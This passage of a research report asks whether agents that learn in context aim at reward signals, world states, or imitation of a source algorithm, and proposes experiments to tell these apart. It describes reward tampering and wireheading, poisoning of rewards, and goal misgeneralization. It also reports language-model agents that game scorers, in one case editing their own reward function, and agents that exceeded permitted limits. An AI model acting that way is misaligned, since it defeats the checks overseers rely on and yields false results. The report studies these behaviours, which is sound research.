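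| An action writes a 1 into the record | Writes if the source learned to | Writes on every move | Goes to the cell, if it can tell a written 1 from a real one |

Experimenters can check the continuation column by running the source algorithm in the altered room and comparing its behavior with the network's. If a distilled network and its source both write, the writing is no evidence that the network itself aims at the number.

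### A goal cell with no other mark

The signal and state hypotheses are much harder to separate. Write sₜ for the agent's position at step t and g for the goal cell. In the plain room, for any record h and any plan,

E[Σ rₜ | h] = Σ P(sₜ = g | h).

The left side is the number of 1s a signal-seeker expects from the plan. The right side is the number of steps a state-seeker expects to spend on the goal. The two seekers give every plan the same score, so they favor the same moves after every record the plain room can produce. An observer who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely will still think so after a million episodes.

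The variants help less than the table suggests, because the goal cell differs from the other cells only in giving 1s. If the network learns that writing also gives 1s, it has no other information showing that these 1s don't count. Everitt and colleagues argue more generally that an ordinary description of a reinforcement learning task can't show whether an agent is tampering with its reward. Somebody also has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions it should operate. Without that, "write" is just a sixth action that gives high reward, and a network that uses it has correctly learned how the new room works.

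The test therefore needs a more complex room, such as one with four coloured tiles that change places at every reset. In each task, standing on one of the colours opens a door that the agent can see, and the reward is 1 for every step on which the door is open. The experimenters train the network in many such rooms, then add a grey tile that writes 1s into the record without opening the door and a lamp that, while on, replaces the door's rewards with blanks, neither of which appeared in training.

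The agent first learns in context that blue opens the door, and what the lamp and the grey tile do. Then the experimenters turn on the lamp. Blue now opens the door but gives no number, while grey gives a 1 but leaves the door closed. A preference for blue would be evidence for the state hypothesis, and a preference for grey for the signal hypothesis. The agent might also aim at neither and, for instance, go to whichever tile it had visited most.

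### Idealized agents that can cheat

The theory of reward tampering concerns what agents with various aims would do if they could control their own inputs. In Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the agent controls its inputs through a *delusion box* that sits between it and the environment. One part of each action acts on the environment as usual, and the other is a small program that the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it.

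Their reinforcement learning agent has the box output the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It needn't be certain that the box exists. If it assigns the box a probability P, using the box is worth at least P per step. If it doesn't use the box, it expects an average reward of r̄ in worlds with a box and at most 1 in worlds without one, so this option is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). It follows that the agent uses the box at the latest when

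P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The threshold is 0.83 when the average reward is 0.8 per step, as in the dark room once the agent has located the goal. It falls to 0.56 when the average is 0.2, so an agent that earns less reward needs less evidence before it cheats.

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't solve the problem if the goal concerns observations. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that wants to observe a certain outcome and whose utility for doing so halves with every step of delay. If seeing an open door takes five steps without the box and one step with it, the agent uses the box once it thinks the box has more than a 1/16 chance of working. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly has the box produce something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment doesn't use the box constantly, because faked observations teach it nothing.

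The prediction-seeking agent in the theory chooses actions that make its future inputs easier to predict. A distilled network differs because it learned from finished recordings, so nothing in its training favoured making its environment more predictable.

The remedy in Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to define utility on the agent's model of the environment. The agent first infers the model that best explains its history of actions and observations. It then averages utility over the states that the environment might be in according to this model:

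u(h) = Σ P(z | h, model) × u(h, z),

where h is the history and z a possible history of the environment's hidden states. Hibbard's own example is his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. In the room with the door, suppose the record has gone blank but the agent is 95 percent sure that the door is open. If an open door is worth 1 and a closed one 0, its utility is 0.95. If it stands on the grey tile and knows that the door is closed, its utility is 0, however many 1s the record contains.

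Hibbard's proposal is a precise version of the state hypothesis, but it has limits. The designer has to describe the target before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in the model. Hibbard also supports the proposal with two examples, not a general proof. Wireheading is a common name for an agent seizing control of its own reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects to Hibbard's argument because some utility functions directly endorse self-delusion. For example, a utility function could value having a camera that shows an open door. Hibbard's conclusion therefore also requires the assumption that utility depends on the environment itself, not on the delusion.

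Everitt and colleagues distinguish between changing the reward function and feeding it false information. In the dark room, for example, an agent could do the first by changing which cell gives reward, and the second by faking the coordinates from which a program computes the reward.

The paper's main example is a grid in which the agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. By mistake, the implemented reward function starts with these signs reversed. The user corrects it if the agent visits them, but the agent can also flip either sign by standing on a special tile. An agent that maximizes observed reward makes both signs positive and brings in all three objects. It observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

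The agent could instead judge the future by its current reward function. It then has no incentive to switch to a function that merely gives higher numbers. But if it foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks, for an intended reward of −2. So an agent can aim at states of the world and still do worse, by the designers' standard, than one that aims only at the reward signal. If the agent using its current function plans as though that function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user and collects diamonds as intended.

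All of these results are about agents defined as having a particular aim. They show what a signal-seeker or a state-seeker would do, but not whether training produces either.

### What training strengthens

The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* concerns a dispute over whether trained agents aim at reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, had argued that they generally don't. Gwern replied that they do for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

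Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights so that actions followed by reward become more likely. In these methods, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces whatever computation led to the action. If the network moved left because it had computed the direction to a cell, the update strengthens that computation. The update strengthens a computation about reward only if the network already had one and that computation contributed to the move.

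Selecting networks for high reward doesn't necessarily produce networks that aim at reward. In the plain dark room, reward always occurs together with reaching the goal cell, so training selects just as strongly for reaching the cell. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of evolution, which selected people for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

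In-context learners change one part of this argument. An ordinary policy doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, so it may have no computation about reward for training to strengthen. A reward-trained meta-learner receives the reward at every step and can't do well without using it, so training strengthens computations that depend on it. But a network can use the reward without aiming at it, just as a driver can follow the signs to Leeds without trying to see as many signs as possible.

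Gwern's claim is easiest to defend for planners. The search program in Son and colleagues' system ranks paths by predicted reward, so the signal hypothesis is true of that system by design. If the record showed that writing produces a 1, and the transformer predicted this correctly, the program would choose to write.

For other networks, a lot depends on how the reward that adjusts the weights is computed. It normally equals the reward that enters the context, but the two can differ. Suppose the write action is available during training. If written 1s count in the weight updates, training on reward favours writing. If the experimenters compute the updates from the real state of the room, writing only wastes moves, and training discourages it. Decision pretraining automatically separates the training signal from the reward in the context, because the labels come from someone who knows the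 real task, and "write" is never the right answer. These are inferences from how the methods work, and they don't cover a write action that first appears after training, when the outcome depends on how the network generalizes.

### When the cues come apart

Langosco and colleagues tested generalization of this kind in agents without in-context learning. In CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, they rewarded their agent only for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. After training, they put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

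So this agent aimed neither at the reward nor at the state that the designers wanted. It had learned to move right, which had always gone together with both. Other versions of the experiment had similar results:

- An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 tests.
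- An agent that needed keys to open chests, and got a reward only for the chests, had trained with too few keys. When keys were plentiful, it usually collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests.

A score alone can hide what an agent aims at. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have run into it 55.50 percent of the time. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

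More varied training improves the agents' behaviour. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels improved it greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level. But these results don't show whether the agents aimed at the coin or at the reward, because touching the coin always produced the reward.

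Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same CoinRun agent had learned different proxies. The part that predicts future reward responded to a location, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move in one direction. A reward prediction inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network's actions aim at what the prediction tracks.

These agents had no record of earlier attempts, so they couldn't detect that running to the end no longer earned reward. An in-context learner has such a record, and if it had been trained on levels with different targets, a few unrewarded runs might be enough for it to try something else. In-context learning might therefore correct some wrong aims of this kind, but the CoinRun experiments didn't test this.

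An agent can also affect its own later inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that do better by changing the data they will receive. For example, a content recommender might change its users' preferences or drive some users away, leaving an audience that is easier to please. In their simulation of this case, strong meta-learners improved their performance in these ways. In simpler tests, meta-learning and Q-learning both sometimes led systems to exploit their influence on later inputs, and a change to the training prevented this.

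The dark room shows why learning across episodes could matter. Suppose a switch takes one whole episode to reach, and every step after that is recorded as a 1. An agent that uses the switch gives up the 16 it would have earned in that episode and gains 4 in each later one. This never helps if training counts each episode separately, but if training counts the total recorded return, the switch raises the total when there are at least six episodes (with six, 100 instead of 96). An agent that learned to use the switch would show that training favoured influencing the signal, but not that the network represents the signal as its goal, since flipping the switch could be a habit like any other.

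### Corrupted rewards

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) comes closest to separating the reward signal from the state of the world in an in-context learner. An attacker falsifies some of the rewards that a decision-pretrained transformer receives, and the transformer's performance is measured by the real rewards.

One of their environments is a 5-by-5 dark room with two hidden goals, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step and the other 2. In 40 percent of steps, the attacker could raise or lower the recorded reward by 1. The researchers trained attackers to reduce the agent's real return. They also trained a second version of the transformer alongside such attackers. Its contexts contained false rewards, but its labels were still the actions that lead to the better goal.

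| | Real return, honest rewards | Real return, under an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision-pretrained transformer | 306.8 | 143.5 |
| Version trained with attackers | 267.4 | 242.2 |

The ordinary network lost more than half its return and the robust one lost less than a tenth, though the robust network did worse when nobody interfered.

The results don't support the interpretation that a signal-seeker turned into a state-seeker. A state-seeker that trusts its readings would also go to the wrong cell if somebody falsified them, so going there doesn't show that an agent wants the false number. Distinguishing the hypotheses requires testing whether an agent would falsify its own readings, and here only the attacker could do that.

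Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the robust network approximates posterior sampling with a "corrected" posterior, which accounts for the attacks. For example, suppose one of two cells is the goal, and an attacker reverses each reading with probability 0.4. The goal shows a 1 on 60 percent of visits and the other cell on 40 percent. A network trained only on uncorrupted rewards should be certain that a cell is the goal after seeing a single 1 there. A network that accounts for reversals should give that cell a probability of only 60 percent. After 50 visits to it, with thirty 1s and twenty 0s, the odds that it is the goal are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or a probability of about 98 percent. If readings were reversed half the time, both cells would show a 1 equally often, and no number of visits would identify the goal.

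In this description, the number is evidence about a hidden fact, and the network acts on that fact. The state hypothesis describes the network this way because the labels always pointed to the better goal, whatever the record showed. But the network also fits a version of the continuation hypothesis in which it predicts the move of an expert who knows the room.

How much the network relies on a reading also depends on the attacks used in training. In a five-armed bandit, a version trained against attackers with a fixed strategy had a regret of 22.8 against attackers of that type, but 88.1 against attackers that adapted to its past behaviour. A version trained against adaptive attackers had a regret of 37.1 against them.

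### Changing rewards

Rewards can also change without anyone falsifying them. Run and Ding point out that an old record can then be useful, obsolete or misleading, and may become useful again if the earlier situation returns. They argue that a good average return doesn't show that an agent adapts to such changes.

For example, suppose an agent earns 16 in each of 90 episodes. Then the goal moves, and for the last ten episodes the agent keeps going to the old cell and earns nothing. Its average is 14.4, or 90 percent of the best possible score, although it never adapted. Run and Ding recommend measuring how well an agent recovers after a change and how much outdated records mislead it.

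Recovery would be evidence against the idea that the network is attached to one particular cell. Comparing the speed of recovery with that of the source algorithm could also test continuation. But recovery can't show whether the network aims at the reward signal or at the state, because after an honest change the new goal and the new source of 1s are again the same cell.

### What a reset erases

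The particular target an agent pursues in these experiments is in its context, so it lasts only as long as that record. If an agent has been going straight to the cell three right and two up, and its context is cleared, it starts searching again. If its record is copied into another copy of the same network, in a room with a different goal, that second agent should head for the cell that held the goal in the first room.

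The weights determine how the agent responds to reward: whether it returns to a place that gave reward, how soon it gives up on one that has stopped giving it, and how much it trusts a single reading. A reset doesn't change any of this. The ordinary transformer and the one trained with attackers both start each task with an empty record, so the difference between them lies in how they respond to reward.

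The CoinRun agent is the opposite case. Its tendency to go right is in its weights, so it persists through every reset, and no record of failures can correct it. In-context learners can have such tendencies too, which may be why RL² failed in Laskin and colleagues' bandit test after the rewards moved from odd to even arms.

A target in the context can disappear even without a reset. Suppose the context holds the last 60 steps, and the agent receives its only 1 on step 53 before the readings go blank. The 1 drops out of the context after step 113. If the agent starts to wander after that, it may have lost the evidence, so the blank-reading test has to take place within the three episodes before the 1 drops out. If the agent keeps going to the cell, it may be doing so because its record still shows it going there, which would favour continuation.

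The distinction also limits the state hypothesis, because "get to that cell" can be an aim for a few episodes at most. A lasting aim would have to be in the weights and apply to every room, such as "get to whatever state the reward points to" or "get 1s". To test for one, experimenters would need to reset the agent and repeat the test with the door and the grey tile, using other colours and different early records. If the agent chose the door each time, the preference would probably be in the weights. If its choice changed with the early records, the same weights could produce an agent that seeks the signal in one room and a state in the next.

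## Do language models that act over many steps show the same pattern?

Large language models can also improve at a task while their weights stay fixed, if the prompt includes their earlier attempts and scores. But they have been trained on far more than the networks discussed so far, most of which learned only from bandits, games and simulated robots. A language model first learns to predict human text, and its developers then usually train it to follow instructions and to earn reward on many other tasks. A rise in its score may therefore come from the record in its context or from something already in its weights. The same uncertainty applies to any claim about what it aims at.

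### Scores in the prompt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested how much a language model can improve from scores alone. Their prompt contains the task and as many earlier attempts as fit, with a number labelled "Reward" after each attempt or step but no explanation of what was wrong. It also includes a short instruction either to try something completely different or to use the earlier attempts to get a higher reward. In one version the two instructions alternate, and in another the model picks one each time. After the model answers, a scorer rates the answer, and the answer and its score are added to the record for the next attempt.

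One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the game and, under a different prompt, scored each step from 0 to 3 by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. In one sample record, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. One attempt starts with 10 + 4, which correctly scores 0 because 9, 13 and 14 can't make 24. Another attempt goes 9 + 10 = 19, 19 − 13 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10, and its steps score 3, 3 and 0. The next attempt only has to keep the first two steps and change the last to 6 × 4 = 24.

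A second test, ScienceWorld, is a text-based simulation with 30 science tasks. It used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and the environment itself awarded up to 100 points per task. The table gives the best score reached over repeated attempts, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | What the model receives between attempts | Game of 24, solved | ScienceWorld, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing; the best of many separate tries counts | 49% | 75 |
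| Self-Refine | Its own written criticism | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | Its own written reflections on the scored attempt | 44% | 74 |
| Scores, alternating instructions | Attempts and scores | 90% | 88 |
| Scores, model picks the instruction | Attempts and scores | 84% | 87 |

In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues also let Self-Refine and Reflexion use rewards from the current attempt, which may be why the gap is smaller there.

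In ScienceWorld, as in the dark room, the reward gives the model information from outside. In the Game of 24, the same model plays and scores, so the scores add no outside information. The model probably still improves because judging a step is easier than finding a good one, an explanation Song and colleagues also give.

### More than retrying

A best-so-far result can only go up, so some of the rise would happen without learning. GPT-4.1 solved 6 percent of the puzzles in a single ordinary attempt. If every puzzle had the same 6 percent chance on each try, 50 independent tries would solve about 95 percent of them. Best-of-N solved only 49 percent, even though it could use the true answers to pick its best try. On many puzzles the model apparently kept producing the same kinds of failure.

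Song and colleagues tested whether the model only needed to be told to vary its answers. When they asked for a different response every time and left out the scores, it did significantly worse. Performance also dropped when they set every reward to 0 and when they kept only the last three attempts. A version that always asked for higher rewards, and never for something different, did about as well as the two main versions.

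These controls make mere retrying an unlikely explanation, but they don't perfectly isolate the effect of the scores. The version that asked only for variety also dropped the instruction to build on good attempts. Scores of zero are also informative, since they mark everything so far as a failure, including steps worth keeping. A cleaner control would keep the same attempts and scores but shuffle which score goes with which attempt.

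The most convincing evidence comes from a task whose answers couldn't have been in the model's training data. Song and colleagues asked the model for the abstracts of papers published after that data ended, and scored each attempt by how much of the real abstract's wording it contained. Best-of-N and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the model that received scores kept improving over 200 attempts, so the scores must have contained information about the hidden text. But this kind of score is easy to exploit, because a longer text can cover more of the wording without being a better abstract.

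Song and colleagues' method did not always beat Self-Refine and Reflexion on other models, although they say it did so consistently. With their method, Qwen3-32B, an open model, rose from 23 to 47 percent on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, while Self-Refine reached 43 percent. With its long reasoning mode switched on, it got 80 percent with their method and 83 percent with Self-Refine. Phi-4, a smaller model, did equally well with their method and with Reflexion on both sets of competition problems. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so a 3-point gap is about one problem.

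They also measured attention inside Qwen3-32B while it wrote stories from a record of low-scoring and high-scoring attempts. In 597 of 2,048 attention heads (29 percent), attention to an attempt correlated with its reward, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. Some heads attended more to successes and others to failures. This is consistent with the model using the reward, but good attempts tend to come late in an improving record, so heads that attend more to recent text could show the same correlation. Switching features off, as Demircan and colleagues did in Llama 3 70B, gives stronger evidence than a correlation.

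The process behaves as reinforcement learning would, so Song and colleagues conclude, by what they call a "duck test", that reinforcement learning emerges in the model. That is a reasonable description of the behaviour, but it leaves open which procedure produces it, for the same reasons as in the dark room. Keeping the steps that scored well and changing the rest would explain a lot of the success in the Game of 24.

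### Numbers or written lessons

Many practical agents do not rely on raw scores. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, describe a loop in which one model attempts a task, another (or the same one) writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, and a further step edits a "playbook" that the agent reads next time. In their notation,

Cₜ₊₁ = f(Cₜ, g(τₜ, rₜ, Cₜ)),

where C is the playbook, τ the record of the attempt, r its outcome, g the diagnosis and f the edit. They compare g to a gradient and f to an optimizer's step, but call the analogy functional and not formal, since a written diagnosis can be vague or simply wrong. The loop also has familiar faults. A playbook rewritten after one freak failure swings back and forth, and a fix for a new case can overwrite a strategy that worked.

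The two papers distinguish learning from search in opposite ways. Vassilyev and colleagues say that reflection turns search into learning because it gives the change a direction. Song and colleagues say that written feedback amounts to new instructions and resembles guided search, whereas a model that receives only numbers has to infer a better answer from its experience. The second view is closer to what this report calls in-context reinforcement learning. In the playbook loop, much of the improvement happens in the separate diagnosis and editing steps, so we can't attribute it to the acting model's response to reward.

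### Early failures in bandits

Language models did poorly in the first careful tests on bandit problems. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a description of the arms and the history of pulls. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a history that the experimenters had already condensed into summary statistics. With the raw history, it did not explore reliably even when it reasoned step by step. An algorithm like UCB computes those statistics itself, so GPT-4 failed at a part of the task that small trained transformers can do.

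In 2025 Song and colleagues still described language models as uncompetitive with standard bandit algorithms and often dependent on such help. The models are several generations old, so these results are best read as describing earlier models rather than current ones.

### Finding the goal by acting

ARC-AGI-3 is the current measure of how well such models learn by acting. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the player starts without knowing the rules or the goal and has to discover both by making moves. People without any preparation solved all 135 games.

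The score for each level depends on how many moves the player needs:

score = (human moves / player's moves)², with a maximum of 1.

The score on each level is the square of the number of moves a person needs divided by the number the model needs. If a person needs 10 moves, a model that needs 20 scores 25 percent and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Because of the squaring, scores can jump without a similar jump in understanding. A model that cuts its moves from 40 to 20 on the same level goes from about 6 to 25 percent. Later levels have more weight.

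One large difference from the dark room is that ARC-AGI-3 gives models no regular reward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that models are not told how they will be scored and never see their score. Each move returns only the new board, as text, and the number of the current level. The benchmark therefore measures learning from interaction, with an occasional increase in the level number in place of a regular reward. To use this signal, the model has to work out which state of the board completes a level.

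Progress has been very fast. The best score at launch was 0.37 percent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's revised paper in April put the best at 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The later figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal's (2026) *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results released in December. A *harness* is the program that connects a model to the game and controls what goes into the model's context.

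| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April, for the March launch | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

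With OpenAI's context management, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Its notes under the standard harness list objects and coordinates, and they contain plans in its own shorthand, such as an order in which to extend and retract parts of a mechanism. One can read these plans directly, without the probes needed to find the Sokoban agent's plans, although a written plan may not be what determines the next move.

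### What the gap says about memory

The two columns come from the same weights playing the same games, so the difference must come from what stays in the context. OpenAI explained this difference using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could read only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retains the reasoning and one, which it calls *compaction*, that summarizes old material instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the same measure.

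Cutting off old moves causes the same forgetting as in Ma and colleagues' interrupted bandit. If the reasoning is lost instead, the evidence may still be there, but the model has to draw the same conclusions again before each move and could make a mistake each time. So a useful record for these models includes conclusions and plans as well as observations and actions.

It isn't clear how much each kind of memory contributes. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none", and the score still rose from 35.2 percent on the standard harness to 96.7 percent with OpenAI's context management. If "none" switches off private reasoning, there was no reasoning to retain, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps the handling of old moves. Testing each context-management setting separately would show how much it contributes.

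A harness can also add knowledge of the games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. The provider settings do not add such knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts settings that were not developed for the benchmark and are open to all users.

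However, not all of the improvement between models comes from better in-context learning. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and The Decoder suggests, without direct evidence, that training on similar puzzles may have helped. It cites a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 gained much less over its predecessor. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them from that game. In Demski's terms, it had located a familiar task. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model.

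### When the score and the task come apart

None of this shows what the models aim at. Testing that requires tasks where the score and the result people want differ, because the continuation, signal and state hypotheses make different predictions only in those tasks.

The experiments of Song and colleagues contain a mild version of this. In their writing task, the model had to produce four paragraphs with prescribed last sentences. Its score was GPT-4.1's rating of the passage's coherence, and a separate automated judge then compared the finished texts. After 50 attempts, this judge preferred the model's latest text to the best-rated of 50 independent tries in 94 percent of comparisons, and to Reflexion's best in 59 percent. So the improvement up to that point did not come only from exploiting the scorer, unless the two judges share the same weaknesses. Song and colleagues report that the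 score kept rising over 50 more attempts, but this is the score the model could see, and it would also rise if the model were exploiting the scorer.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how such exploitation can develop. An agent told to increase engagement on Twitter can read its earlier posts and make the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. Pan and colleagues call this output refinement. They also describe policy refinement, in which the agent changes its whole plan in response to feedback and may do something its user never authorized. In both cases the weights stay the same and the harm grows over repeated rounds of feedback, so a test of a single response would miss it.

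McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, tasks with scoring rules that could be gamed. Without any training on such tasks, the models could learn to exploit the rules just by reflecting on earlier attempts in their context. The researchers also used this process to collect high-scoring answers and trained GPT-4o mini on them. After this training had changed its weights, the model in very rare cases edited its own reward function, which is close to the "write" action in the dark room.

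METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents that went beyond their permitted limits in one evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Behavior like this fits the signal hypothesis better than the other two hypotheses, but several explanations in which the reward record plays only a small part fit it equally well.

### Other sources of the same conduct

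The simplest alternative explanation is that the models are following instructions. Song and colleagues prompted the model to try its best to achieve higher rewards. A model that pursues reward is then doing what it was told, so its behavior is not evidence of how a growing record of rewards affects it. The engagement agent was likewise assigned to pursue engagement.

Human text is another source, since it contains many stories about people who cheat on exams or bend the rules to meet a target. A model that continues such text could plausibly do the same in a similar setting. The label "Reward" also matters, because a language model can already infer from the word that higher numbers are better, whereas a network in the dark room had to learn this from its training.

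Finally, developers train these models on reward, often with automatic scorers. If finding flaws in a scorer increased reward during training, the weights may already encode a habit of looking for them before the first attempt. The experiment with GPT-4o mini shows that training can strengthen such a habit. A model with this habit might need the context only to learn where the flaw is. It would still be learning in context, but its aim of finding a flaw would come from training.

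So one can't credit the conduct of these models to in-context reinforcement learning alone. Separating the sources requires changing one at a time.

### Comparisons that would separate them

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent makes ten attempts at a programming task whose scorer has a flaw. The experimenters vary the instruction and the scores, keep the earlier attempts in the record identical, and count how often the tenth attempt exploits the flaw.

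| Instruction | No scores | Shuffled scores | True scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Get a high score | 10% | 11% | 30% |

With the instruction to solve the task, true scores add 6 points over shuffled ones. Everything else is the same, so this difference is the effect of the information in the scores. The instruction to seek a high score adds 8 points when there are no scores. With that instruction, the effect of true scores grows to 19 points, so most of the exploitation in the bottom right cell depends on it.

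Even the 6 points could come from a habit that reward training put into the weights. The experimenters could check by repeating the test with a version of the same model saved before that training. If the effect disappears, training produced the habit and the context only triggered it. This test only works if the earlier version can do the task.

Experimenters could test the role of language by calling the number "k" instead of "Reward" and not saying whether high or low is good. If the model then stops responding to the number, it had been responding largely to the word's meaning. If it still raises k when k has no bearing on the task, reward training is the more likely cause.

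They could also move an exploiting agent's record to a fresh copy of the model and clear the original's, as in the dark room. If the fresh copy exploits the scorer at once and the original stops, the behavior depends on the record. The fresh copy might still just be continuing the text, because a text full of exploits is likely to continue with another one. To check for this, they could give a fresh copy the same attempts with all the scores removed.

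An equivalent of the test with the door and the grey tile would give an agent one tool that repairs a program without changing the displayed score, and another that changes the displayed score without repairing the program. The instruction would have to avoid mentioning either the score or the repair, since naming one would indicate which tool to use. Such a neutral instruction is difficult to write for a model that has learned to guess what its users want.

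All of these comparisons require experimenters to read and edit the agent's record. In GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 runs, part of that record was private reasoning that ARC Prize could not see, so only the model's provider could currently run all of the comparisons.
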